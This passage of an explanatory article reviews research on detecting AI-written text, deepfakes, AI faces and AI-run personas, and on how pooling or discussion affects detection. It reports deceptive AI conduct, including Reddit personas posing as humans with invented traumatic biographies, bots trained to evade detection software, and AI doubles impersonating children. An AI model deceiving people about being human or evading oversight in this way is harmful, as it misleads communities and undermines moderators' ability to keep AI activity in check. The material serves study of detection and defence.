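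The study's closest test to forum writing was a pilot with stories from a Reddit writing forum. One reader who later joined the panel correctly identified 97% of the AI-written stories and 93% of the human ones. (The appendix labels the second figure a false positive rate, but that would contradict its statement that readers found stories easier than articles.) Inexperienced readers also did better with stories. Reddit users wrote "u" for "you", typed in capitals and were often crude, but nobody had told the model to write that way, which anyone setting up a persona could easily do.

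### Tests with newer models

There appears to be no repeat of this experiment in which a panel votes on text from the models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), used a single informed reader, who judged 120 introductions to scientific papers without knowing how many were AI-written. Claude had written half of them. The reader judged 108 correctly, mistaking six AI introductions for human and six human ones for AI. A skilled person can thus still recognize at least some recent AI writing, but a study with one reader can't show whether pooling judgments helps.

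Subject expertise does not make up for unfamiliarity with how models write. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes a study in which 63 German university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones. It also includes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows could not tell which applicants' personal statements were AI-written. Training has not made readers reliable either, at least with older models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. A test on known examples is therefore a better way to choose panel members than a professional title or a short course.

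*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) counts many people's votes on each document, though the documents mix human and AI work. Judges looked at pairs of documents and chose the one that seemed human. The writers had a chatbot available and worked in two groups under different degrees of scrutiny. In the control group, judges chose each document as the human one between 30% and 62% of the time, so they were never close to unanimous. The strongest exceptions in the whole experiment were two documents by a writer who never messaged the chatbot, which judges chose 72% and 76% of the time. The share of votes might indicate how much a model contributed, which a yes-or-no verdict can't, but this idea rests on one writer, and excluding that writer weakened the difference between the two groups.

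Software now rivals a human panel at judging single texts. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram matched the panel's recall, with a few more false alarms. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, did less well. Even with the guide to the readers' clues, it caught at most 78% of the AI-written articles overall and one of the 30 in the last set. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models can now tell from one text whether a person or an AI wrote it. People who vote on single posts may therefore add little to a good model's judgment, but they may still add evidence from their dealings with an account, such as a broken promise or a story that changed.

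### Videos and voices

Researchers have pooled many more judgments of deepfakes, which are videos, voices or pictures that software has altered or created. The cues differ from those in text, but the math for combining votes is the same.

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, showed people ten-second videos of unknown actors and asked how confident they were that each was fake. On 50 videos, half of them fake, recruited participants were right 66% of the time. Averaging their answers for each video raised this to 76%. Visitors who found the website themselves and watched at least ten videos were right 72% of the time individually and 86% when averaged. The best detection software of the time scored 80%. (In newer tests by Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection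 in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, 200 people did better than 95 detectors on two sets of videos.)

Pooling clearly improved accuracy, but it also had a clear limit. Nearly a thousand visitors or more saw each video, yet the average judgment of the more persistent visitors was still wrong on seven of the 50. Poor picture quality was one cause, because averaging can't recover details that nobody could see. The average judgment of the recruited participants was right on eight of the 14 videos that were grainy, blurry or dark, and on 29 of the other 36.

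*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) found a case where voting did harm. Ten paid workers judged each of 96 videos, 48 from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. Three quarters of the videos had altered sound, pictures or both. The study compared a majority vote, which counted ties as authentic, with Dempster-Shafer, a method that gives more weight to workers who did well on their other videos.

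| Collection | Method | Authentic videos flagged | Altered videos missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M | one worker | 22.5% | 54.7% | 53% |
| AV-Deepfake1M | majority | 8.3% | 72.2% | 44% |
| AV-Deepfake1M | weighted | 25.0% | 63.9% | 46% |
| Trusted Media Challenge | one worker | 22.5% | 36.7% | 67% |
| Trusted Media Challenge | majority | 8.3% | 44.4% | 65% |
| Trusted Media Challenge | weighted | 16.7% | 33.3% | 71% |

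The majority vote raised fewer false alarms than individual workers but missed more fakes, much like the paid workers on Renren. It was less accurate than the average worker in both collections, partly because a large share of the videos were altered. If half the videos had been authentic, the majority would have scored about 60% against a single worker's 61% in the first collection, and 74% against 70% in the second. Giving the better workers' votes more weight caught some of the missed fakes but raised more false alarms. The two voting methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

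Lowering the threshold has limits here too. In the first collection, 35 of the 36 altered videos received a flag from at least one of the ten workers, as did all 36 in the second. But if each worker independently flags 22.5% of authentic videos by mistake, about 92% of authentic videos would also receive at least one flag.

The AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold. For deepfaked speech, *Warning* reports an AUROC of about 74% for individual listeners and 95.5% for the averaged answers to each clip. The answers together therefore contained far more information than any one listener's verdict. Hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped individual listeners only slightly, and the benefit disappeared after averaging.

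### Faces

The evidence on AI-generated faces is mixed, as *Training human super recognizers detection and discrimination of AI generated faces* notes. *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces* (Kramer and Cartledge, 2024) found that accuracy rose with crowd size. But in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, pooling ordinary participants' answers did not help, while pooling those of eight "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, did.

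Shared errors likely explain the difference. The ordinary participants in the second experiment tended to assume that older-looking faces were real. Pooling can also fail because too few people suspect a face in the first place. *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, from the University of Leeds, describes tests with 664 people in which untrained participants of typical ability identified only 31% of the fake faces and super-recognizers 41%, so a majority vote in either group would miss most of them.

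Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people rated how artificial 320 AI-generated faces looked. When the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings matched closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.83 for the full set of raters. Yet only 82 of the faces reliably looked artificial to them. Adding raters would have measured people's impressions of the other 238 more precisely, but it would not have revealed that those faces were artificial too.

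Kramer and Cartledge tested one remedy for a mistaken majority. They asked each participant for a verdict and for an estimate of how many others would agree. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than the participants predicted. If 45% of judges call a face artificial but the judges expected only 30% to do so, the rule picks "artificial", even though most people voted the other way. The idea is that people who notice a subtle flaw often expect others to miss it, while people who miss it expect everyone to agree with them. A simple majority worked best in small crowds, but this rule did better in larger ones. A forum could try it by adding a second question to its reports, though nobody seems to have tested it on AI-run accounts.

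Some of these face results are already out of date because individuals can spot fakes from some newer generators fairly well. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) analyzes a test with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, in which individuals recognized about 85% of the AI-generated portraits and about 86% of the real photographs. Whether pooling is worthwhile can therefore depend on the generator.

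Kramer and Cartledge also tested whether one person can act as a small crowd by having participants rate all the faces twice and averaging each person's two answers. This helped very little, although averaging different people's answers did help. Participants had no new evidence the second time and presumably judged the faces in the same way. A forum member who rereads a suspicious comment is in much the same position, unless the account has since posted something new.

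## What happens when judges talk to one another

A judge gains little by rereading a comment alone, but can get new evidence by talking to someone who has read other posts by the same account. If a persona claims a childhood in Leeds in one comment and in Ohio in another, judges who have each read only one of them may notice the contradiction by talking, but can't discover it by voting. Judges can also plan questions together. For example, one might ask the persona about a story it told in March, while another who read the story then checks the answer.

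This only works if people mention what they know, and often they don't. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups that chose among three candidates after each member had received only part of the information. The groups shared most when a language model moderated the discussion for the whole group. Even then, only half of them ended up with at least two members who knew all the strengths of the best candidate. Those participants knew what decision they had to make, whereas a forum reader who sees a passing reference to Leeds has no reason to think it matters.

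### When the first accusation wins

Discussion also has the drawback that the judges' votes stop being independent. This is easiest to see when judges announce their verdicts one after another. Suppose that half of all accounts are AI-run and that each judge has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. If the first two judges both say "AI", a sensible third judge will say "AI" too, even with the opposite impression, because two impressions outweigh one. The same applies to every later judge. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

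The group therefore settles on an answer as soon as such a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the answer is right in

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69%

of cases, however many people join in. A secret majority vote among 25 such judges would be right 85% of the time, and among 101 judges 98% of the time. Economists call this an information cascade. A moderator who sees a hundred people in a thread agree that an account is AI-run may be looking at two people's impressions and 98 echoes.

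Real people are less deferential than this, and they can give reasons as well as verdicts. If the first judge says that an account must be human because it makes typos, the others can point out that a model can make typos on request. So hearing a judge's reasons should be more useful than seeing only the verdict.

### Seeing other people's picks and hearing their reasons

Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with judges working alone and together, reported in *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?* They cut 50 news articles to three paragraphs each and replaced one paragraph in each article with text by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The judges had to pick the machine's paragraph, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

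The non-experts were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. One set judged the articles alone. A second set then did the same task and could see the first set's choices, but never talked to anyone. The experts were 18 freelancers recruited for their background in English and writing. They first worked alone, then met on Zoom in groups of three for one and a half to three hours.

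| Judges | Alone | With others | Gain | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, who saw earlier picks | 44.99% | 51.35% | 6.36 points | 0.054 |
| Experts, who talked in groups of three | 56.11% | 68.87% | 12.76 points | 0.000013 |

The paper gives the gains as 6.36% and 12.76%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, the experts picked the right paragraph about 23% more often when they worked together.

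The gain was twice as large with reasons as with bare picks, but the difference may not be due to the reasons, because the two halves of the experiment also differed in the judges' skill, pay and time spent. The experts had also seen the articles once before, whereas the workers who saw earlier picks were new to them. The small gain among non-experts just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

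The experts' reasons give some idea of what the conversations changed. The next table, calculated from the frequencies that Uchendu and colleagues published, shows how often the experts were right when they gave a particular reason.

| Reason given | Right when alone | Right in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks common sense | 80% | 83% |
| Logical errors | 67% | 78% |
| Lacks coherence | 60% | 78% |
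| Contradicts earlier sentences | 54% | 80% |
| Grammatical problems | 52% | 67% |
| Any reason (overall accuracy) | 56% | 69% |

Lone experts who thought they had found a contradiction were right no more often than usual, but groups that cited one were right 80% of the time. This may be because the other two members checked the claim and rejected it if the sentences could be reconciled. Grammar remained a poor guide even in groups, perhaps because a real mistake doesn't show whether a person or a model made it. These faults are typical of GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a paragraph. Current models rarely do, so a group today would have fewer such faults to discuss.

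### Would a vote have done as well?

The experiment compares groups of three with individuals, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from talking, because three people can also beat one by voting. If three experts who are each right 56% of the time had picked a paragraph separately and gone with the most popular choice, they would have been right about 65% of the time. (This assumes unrelated errors, wrong picks that split evenly between the two human paragraphs, and a random choice when all three disagree.) A vote could therefore have produced about eight of the 13 points. Talking may have added the rest, or more if the experts tended to make the same errors, which would have made a vote less accurate.

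Researchers at Stanford University compared judges who talked to one another with judges who didn't, though they tested misinformation instead of AI-written text. They gave ten social media posts on health, civics and science, half of them false, to each of 124 students working alone and to 40 groups of three, who discussed each post and had to agree on a verdict. They then combined the lone students' answers into a thousand simulated groups of three.

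| | All posts | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student | 76.0% | 82.1% | 69.8% |
| Three students who discussed | 80.3% | 89.5% | 71.0% |
| Majority of three separate students | 83.8% | 90.1% | 77.5% |
| All three separate students right | 45.7% | 57.1% | 34.4% |

The discussion groups were better than individuals at recognizing false posts, but no better at recognizing true ones. The simulated majorities scored three and a half points higher overall than the groups, although that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). The groups did much better than simulated trios in which all three members had to be right. The researchers take this as a sign that collaboration has some promise, since their groups also had to reach a consensus. But such trios are very easy to beat, because they fail whenever any member makes a mistake, and so do far worse than one student.

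This result gives forums a reason to start with a vote, which takes less effort than a discussion and was at least as accurate here. But it only partly applies to AI-run personas. A false health claim conflicts with things people know or can work out, whereas a persona's comment can be entirely true and sensible. The students were also right about three-quarters of the time on their own, and a majority vote works well when judges are that accurate. When most judges are wrong, as they were about GPT-4.5 in San Diego, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge.

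Discussion might help more in those cases. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports on four experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago, who found that groups were somewhat better than individuals at spotting lies, but only if the members conferred before deciding. According to the same article, the average listener catches a lie less than half the time. A majority vote among such listeners wouldn't help, but one person with a good argument can still persuade two others. Recognizing a current language model may be closer to this situation than to the Stanford task. However, the argument has to be sound, and many people are convinced by unsound ones, such as the argument from casual spelling.

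Discussion might also produce these gains by making people think about the material a second time. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, tested this with 111 students who judged four news stories, two real and two fake. The students then either wrote down their own arguments about each story or discussed it for six minutes in a group of three, and judged it again. On a six-point scale, accuracy on the fake stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. After solitary reflection it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which was not statistically significant. Thinking again therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit.

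Average accuracy on the real stories fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15. The students may simply have become more suspicious, which helps with fake stories and hurts with real ones, but it is hard to tell with only two stories of each kind. In a search for AI-run accounts, a group that becomes more suspicious through discussion will catch more personas but also wrongly accuse more people.

To guard against domineering members, Carbone and colleagues also had everyone give an initial view, in an order set by the experimenter, before open discussion began. This ensures that quiet members are heard, but it doesn't prevent a cascade, since the last speaker has heard all the others. However, each student had recorded a private judgment beforehand. A forum could also collect private judgments before opening a thread, then count those independent votes and still record what people thought after talking.

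*Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* cites research in which groups detected deception better than individuals did, especially when the members had worked together before. Group size made no significant difference. The paper adds that people in larger groups tend to participate less and leave the effort to others. A few regulars who know each other could therefore be better at spotting an AI-run persona than a large group of strangers.

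### Schoolchildren and their AI doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to a group discussing which personas are AI-run, a game called DoppelBot that was tested with American middle school students. Three to five children chat on laptops under code names with an equal number of AI doubles. Each double imitates one child, copying the child's way of typing and using details such as their hobby and favorite animal. The doubles ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

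A round of chat lasts 100 seconds and starts with a question that everyone has to answer, such as which superpower they would choose. The children then vote. A player who gets a majority of the votes is out, and if nobody does, everyone stays. The children win if they remove all the doubles.

Each child can immediately recognize the double that claims to be them. But with three children in the game, one vote is not a majority. The other two see two players who both insist they are, say, Carlos, and the real Carlos has to convince at least one other child. The outcome therefore depends on whether what one child knows can spread through the group while a machine contradicts it.

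At a summer camp, the children played on two days. On the second day, they filled in worksheets about their slang and favorite topics, and the researchers used the answers to improve the doubles. By several measures, the doubles' messages became more similar to the children's. Even so, the share of the children's votes that went against an AI rose from 79.3% to 86.7%. The evidence that their accuracy really improved is weak (*p* = 0.10), but it is encouraging that it didn't fall.

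The children's tactics changed more clearly. Random or chaotic messages fell from 38% of those the researchers classified on the first day to 9% on the second. Messages that coordinated votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%, and those that exploited something the AI couldn't know rose from 3.0% to 15.4%. One child asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" The same child asked how many people were in the chat, and found that a double would answer six when only three of the players were human. Another child told the others not to answer questions, presumably so that only the doubles would.

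These questions work because the children shared a room that the model couldn't see. Members of an online forum usually have no shared room, and a persona can often read the same old threads as they do. Forum members would have to ask about something that isn't in the threads, such as what happened at a meet-up, and that would also exclude every genuine member who wasn't there.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. At the start of a game with three children, three of the five other players are AI, so a random vote is right 60% of the time. A child who always votes for their own double is right every time until it leaves the game. Two of the other four players are AI, so a random vote among them is right half the time. The published average combines the easy votes against a child's own double with the harder votes against other players.

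Herding could also have inflated the rise on the second day, since copying becomes more common as players coordinate more. If one child identifies a double and two others vote the same way because they were told to, the game records three correct votes but only one person made a judgment. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting may have encouraged herding. The difference between the days was significant in their statistical model of 215 votes. The model allows for differences between players, but it appears to treat votes in the same round as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

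Groups could also agree on the wrong player. The children often voted out classmates who used correct spelling and grammar. One said of the first round that "the human was talking like an AI."

No children played alone, so the experiment can't show whether the discussion helped them. It may not have been necessary. Two researchers who later read the full transcripts, with no time limit and no chance to ask questions, identified about 92% of the players correctly on both days. They had more experience than the children and settled their disagreements together, so the two groups can't be compared fairly. But the researchers' equal accuracy on both days suggests that the second day's transcripts were no easier, and that the children had learned something. The children may have learned mostly the habits of one small model, such as repeating a phrase or calling people "fam", a word that one child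 hadn't heard anyone use in about three years.

### Other games with a hidden AI

A simpler game gives a better idea of how well individuals identify an AI after a group conversation. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games with seven to twelve players, including a small Llama model that decided when to speak. The human players knew that an AI was taking part. When asked after each game which player was the AI, they were right 59.6% of the time overall, compared with about 15% for a random guess.

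Pooling those answers could have worked very well, because correct guesses all name the same player while wrong ones are spread over several. If seven players each had a 60% chance of naming the AI, and their errors were unrelated, the most frequently named player would be the AI more than nine times in ten. The actual figure could be lower, since everyone had watched the same conversation and may have suspected the same innocent person. Eckhaus and colleagues also found that the most talkative player in a round was the one most likely to be voted out. Those votes were about who belonged to the mafia, but they show that speaking a lot can draw suspicion and doesn't always give someone control of a group.

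The Turing Game puts two people and one AI in a shared chat. Michal Lewandowski, Simon Schmid and colleagues describe it in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). Each person decides separately which of the other two is the machine, and they win only if both are right. Two people guessing at random would win a quarter of the time. The human players won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, so the average player was right in at least 76% of them.

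That is far better than the judges in San Diego did against GPT-4.5. Sharing a chat may have helped, because each person could question the machine and also see its answers to the other person. But the bots were different, and the players had chosen to play. They also gave up in a quarter of all games, possibly the hardest ones. Counting every game, the human players won only 48%. Their success rate rose with game length up to about three minutes, then leveled off.

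### When the persona joins the discussion

In all of these games, the AI takes part in the conversation about who is the AI. A persona on a forum can also deny an accusation, accuse somebody else or vouch for another persona. In the cascade described above, two personas that spoke first and agreed could decide the outcome for everyone who followed.

If AI personas join the judges' discussion, they may do much of the talking. In the three-minute group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, each model sent about three and a half times as many messages as each person, and in most rooms the models wrote between 60% and 95% of the conversation. Half of the participants whom the human judges picked as human were models. The people judged separately at the end, but if they had decided by counting the opinions voiced in the chat, the models' opinions would usually have outnumbered theirs.

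A persona can also affect a group without discussing anyone's identity. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into teams of three for ten-minute text discussions. Some teams included one or two AI members instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Nobody told the participants that AI might be involved, and afterwards they had limited ability to say which teammates were machines. Contrarian personas lowered the quality of the discussion and made people feel less safe speaking up. These effects held after the researchers controlled for how well participants had detected the personas. In a group trying to identify a persona, someone who feels less safe may withhold a useful observation, such as the mention of Leeds.

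## Who looks and who reports in an open community

Nobody asks the members of an open forum to judge whether a model runs an account. Their separate suspicions therefore lead to a collective judgment only if people see the account's posts, some of them suspect that a model writes the posts, some of those who suspect this report the account, and somebody notices that the separate reports concern the same account.

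Each step loses people, and the losses multiply:

expected reports = *N* × *s* × *q* × *r*

where *N* is the number of members, *s* the share who see the account's posts, *q* the share of those who suspect it, and *r* the share of suspicious members who report it. Suppose a forum has 100,000 members, 1% of them come across a persona, 5% of those suspect it, and 5% of the suspicious ones file a report. Fifty people then have doubts, but the moderators can expect only two or three reports. If members act independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one report arrives but only a 4% chance that six or more do. For a persona with a hundred readers instead of a thousand, the chance of even one report is 22%.

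In the last step, moderators can lose what the earlier steps produced. If the two or three reports concern different comments and the moderators handle each comment separately, each report looks like one reader's hunch.

As with the Botometer checks, the raw number of reports also depends on the size of an account's audience. If a human member had 10,000 readers and 1% of them were suspicious, the same reporting rate would produce five reports. That is twice as many as the persona gets, even though the persona's readers were five times as likely to suspect it.

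### Five days among 80 bots

The closest test of this sequence is the five-day experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analyzed. The organizers recruited 225 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to spend at least half an hour a day on DartPost, a social network built for research. Only 86 took part actively, 32 of them every day. Of the network's 305 accounts, 80 were bots promoting four positions, such as a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million.

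A learning algorithm chose when each bot would post, like, follow somebody or stay quiet, and whether its posts were positive or negative. In training, the algorithm earned rewards for gaining human followers and shifting their opinions, and lost points when a detection program suspended one of its bots. This trained the bots to evade software, not people. The algorithm also controlled the bots' behavior more than their prose, so the results apply only loosely to personas that pass as human mainly through good writing.

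At the end of each day, a survey asked participants which accounts they suspected. They could earn a bonus for accurate detection, but nobody told them whether their reports were right. The daily survey made reporting much easier than on a forum, where members have to think of it themselves. Even so, participants reported only 77 of the 305 accounts (25%).

| Reports received | Accounts | Bots among them | Share of bots |
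|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 38 | 17% |
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| 2 | 19 | 12 | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 3, or 5 to 11 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| All accounts | 305 | 80 | 26% |

La Gatta and colleagues see a clear rise in these shares, and the shares do rise steadily across the first four rows. They left out accounts with more than four reports because there were so few at each number. The fifth row, calculated from the totals, shows that those 21 accounts taken together were no more likely to be bots than accounts with a single report. In their conclusion, they themselves call the number of reports an unreliable sign.

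They attribute the missed bots to people judging only some of the accounts. But dozens of participants may have read an unreported account's posts and taken it for a person. A moderator would need different remedies for the two cases, since showing an account to more people helps only if nobody has examined it yet.

### Checking the arithmetic

The simplest way to pool these reports is to flag every account that received at least one. La Gatta and colleagues give the accuracy of this rule as 58%, but their counts imply 76%. The rule would correctly flag 42 bots and leave 190 people alone, so it would be right about 232 of the 305 accounts. Flagging nobody would be right about 225, or 74%.

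All six accuracies in the paper's comparison of pooling rules fit a smaller set of 166 accounts, which equals the 80 bots plus the 86 people who took part actively. The table reconstructs the results for that set and adds two rules that require no judgment.

| Rule | Bots flagged (of 80) | Active people flagged (of 86) | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 report | 42 | 31 | 58% | 0.55 | 58% |
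| At least 2 | 33 | 23 | 59% | 0.49 | 58% |
| At least 3 | 26 | 13 | 67% | 0.44 | 60% |
| At least 4 | 22 | 12 | 65% | 0.39 | 58% |
| At least 5 | 14 | 9 | 61% | 0.27 | 55% |
| Reports weighted by quality | 41 | 20 | 67% | 0.58 | 64% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 52% |
| Flag everybody | 80 | 86 | 48% | 0.65 | 48% |

The smaller set of 166 accounts is the fairer test, because 135 of the 190 people whom nobody reported were recruits who had hardly used the site, and not suspecting them took no skill. The odds of being a bot were six times as high for reported accounts as for unreported ones across all 305 accounts, but only twice as high among the 166.

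The participants reported 53% of the bots and 36% of the active people. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in thirty experiments, so the reports probably contain some information, but not much. At the same rates on a forum where 10% of accounts are AI-run, about 14% of the reported accounts would be AI-run, compared with 10% of accounts picked at random.

The recall may be somewhat too low, however, because some of the 38 unreported bots may never have posted anything for participants to see. Each of the four campaigns began with five active bots and held fifteen in reserve, which the algorithm could activate when the detection program suspended others.

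Requiring five reports instead of one raised precision only from 58% to 61% and lost two thirds of the bots that the crowd had found. If the reports had been independent, the gain should have been large. If 86 participants each had the same small chance of reporting any given bot, and 53% of bots received at least one report, only about one bot in a thousand would receive five or more. But 14 of the 80 bots did, and so did nine people. The reports must have been concentrated on a few accounts, perhaps because those accounts were the most visible or because they shared a trait that many participants mistook for a sign of a bot.

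Some of the piling up may also come from participants who reported the same account on several days. That could explain why this table shows 39 accounts with at least three reports, while the counts in the earlier table allow for at most 28. A forum that counts reports should at least check that they come from different people.

### Giving better reporters more weight

La Gatta and colleagues found F1 scores of 0.533 for the average reporter, 0.549 for the any-report rule, and 0.582 for a rule that gave more weight to reports from better reporters. The crowd seems to have narrowly beaten its average member, and to have done better still with weighting.

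In the first comparison, the researchers probably scored each reporter on fewer accounts than the crowd, so the two scores are hard to compare. To score 0.533 on all 80 bots, a reporter who never accused a human would have to report 29 of them. Most of the bots that participants caught had only one or two reports, so there were too few correct reports for the average reporter to have done this. Flagging every account would have scored 0.65, higher than all three scores.

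The weighted rule adds up the F1 scores of everyone who reported an account and flags the account if the total reaches 0.533, the score of one average reporter. It cleared 11 people whom the any-report rule had wrongly flagged, but missed one bot that the any-report rule had caught. La Gatta and colleagues write that the weighted rule was right in all 12 cases where the two rules disagreed, but their recall figures imply it was right in 11. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would rarely happen by chance.

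The result may not reflect skill either, because the researchers calculated the weights from the same answers they used to test the rule. Suppose one participant reported two accounts that both belonged to people. This participant's F1 is 0, so neither report counts, and the rule clears both people unless somebody else reported them. The rule has used the answer key to remove two mistakes. Selecting the best-performing paid workers on Renren had the same flaw.

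La Gatta and colleagues argue that a platform could get such scores by periodically auditing its reporters. This is sensible, but an audit would score people on one set of accounts and apply the weights to another. The same data could have provided a fair test, for example by calculating the weights from the first three days and applying them to accounts that participants first reported during the last two. Until somebody does this, the experiment is evidence that reports carry a weak signal and that most members of a crowd miss most bots, but it doesn't establish that pooling improved the judgments.

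### Five days of practice

Participants seem to have learned little over time. On the first day they made only five reports, all of them wrong. From the second day onward, their performance stayed about the same. But the statistical test for a trend used only five daily scores, so it could have detected only a very large improvement. The accounts also changed, because the algorithm could replace suspended bots with new ones. Participants never found out which of their reports were right.

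Contact with the bots looks like a more promising predictor of how well people detect them. People who gave a larger share of their likes and follows to bots scored higher on precision, recall and F1, and the share of likes going to bots accounted for about 30% of the variation in F1. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that people learn how bots behave by interacting with them.

A simpler explanation is that somebody who follows many bots sees more of them and so has more to report. Bots also make up a larger share of the accounts that person encounters, so even random accusations would be right more often. To tell whether people learn to spot bots through contact or just have more chances to report them, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of contact and then test everyone on the same new accounts.

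The results for receiving attention from bots were less consistent. In the main text, receiving likes from bots was associated with better detection, but receiving follows from them was not. In the paper's appendix, these two results are reversed.

The results on who reports well are also hard to use. La Gatta and colleagues found that participants aged 35 or over did better than younger ones (F1 of 0.57 against 0.34), and native English speakers did much better than others (0.52 against 0.15). The 14 participants with a bachelor's degree or less scored 0.54, and the 72 with a higher degree scored 0.07. If each group's score were the average of its members' individual scores, the average weighted by group size would be the same however the 86 participants were split. But it is 0.45 when they are split by gender and 0.15 when they are split by education. The group scores must therefore measure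 something other than the average member's ability, so they are a poor guide to whose reports a forum should trust.

### Silence on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview were a test of the same steps without a nightly survey. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers created 34 accounts, and Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else without notifying the account holders. The remaining 13 match the number of active accounts the CMV Mod Team listed when it told the community about the experiment.

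The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments over roughly four months, about 250 more than Jaidka and Ahmed found in the archive. In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers write that they commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed 478 after discarding those that were later deleted.

People read these comments. The accounts earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. In two of the three versions of the experiment, members who had started a discussion gave 17% or 18% of the comments a delta, the forum's award for changing their mind. Someone who awards a delta has usually thought about the argument, so at least the first step, seeing the account, happened many times.

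The draft's statement that users "never raised concerns" about AI is therefore striking, but the researchers were in a poor position to know. They wrote it while the experiment was still running, before they could ask anybody. They could see public replies to their comments, but not reports, which go privately to the moderators, or doubts that readers kept to themselves.

The forum's rules probably discouraged public accusations as well. In their announcement, the moderators assured people wondering how to discuss fake AI accounts "without violating Rule 3" that the rule did not forbid it in that one thread. Evidently they expected members to think that calling another user a fake would normally break the rules. Such a rule gives suspicious members a reason to stay silent, so their silence is weak evidence that they noticed nothing.

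At least one member did notice. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he became interested in one of the accounts because they were active in some of the same discussions. He first took it for part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but its comments made no sense as propaganda. He concluded it was a bot but never reported it, which he now regrets.

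MacGregor told this story after learning which accounts were AI-run, so hindsight may have made his suspicion seem firmer than it was. Still, the story fits what one would expect if longer contact helps. He had met the same account in several threads and compared its comments with a theory about who was behind it, while most members would have seen it only once. The process then failed at the third step, and since nobody else seems to have come forward, there were no other reports to combine with his.

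A report might not have achieved much. MacGregor says the forum receives tens of thousands of comments a day and that the moderators recruited him partly because of a backlog of reports. At 20,000 comments a day, about one in 1,350 would have come from the experiment. The players in AI21's game caught 60% of bots and wrongly suspected 27% of people. If the moderators had read every comment and judged equally well, only about one in 600 of the comments they flagged would have come from the experiment. Moderators therefore depend on members to point out which accounts deserve a closer look.

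The timing of the accounts' replies also gave few clues that they were AI-run. The researchers' program waited at least ten minutes, and about 15 on average, before replying to a new post. For each reply, the models wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.

The accounts' biographies were a weaker point. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that described being raped at 15, another that mentioned working at a domestic violence shelter, and a third, named genevievestrome, that wrote "as a Black man". The woman's name doesn't prove that the last claim was false, because people on Reddit pick names at random. But the models wrote each reply using only the post they were answering and, in one version, a profile of the person who had written it. The researchers describe no step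 that compared a new claim with the account's earlier ones. A member who read an account's whole history might have found contradictions, but members had no particular reason to do that.

Reddit's filters removed 21 of the 34 accounts, while members publicly exposed none. The filters didn't necessarily recognize AI writing, since spam filters can act on other signs, such as many new accounts that behave alike. The removals also gave members fewer chances to catch those accounts, and the 13 that remained may have been the least conspicuous.

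Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit also suspended the listed accounts after the announcement. MacGregor says the moderators had checked the accounts and found them to be AI-generated. Like the participants in the WhatsApp study, the moderators could recognize the AI once somebody had told them where to look.

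### Accounts that members did expose

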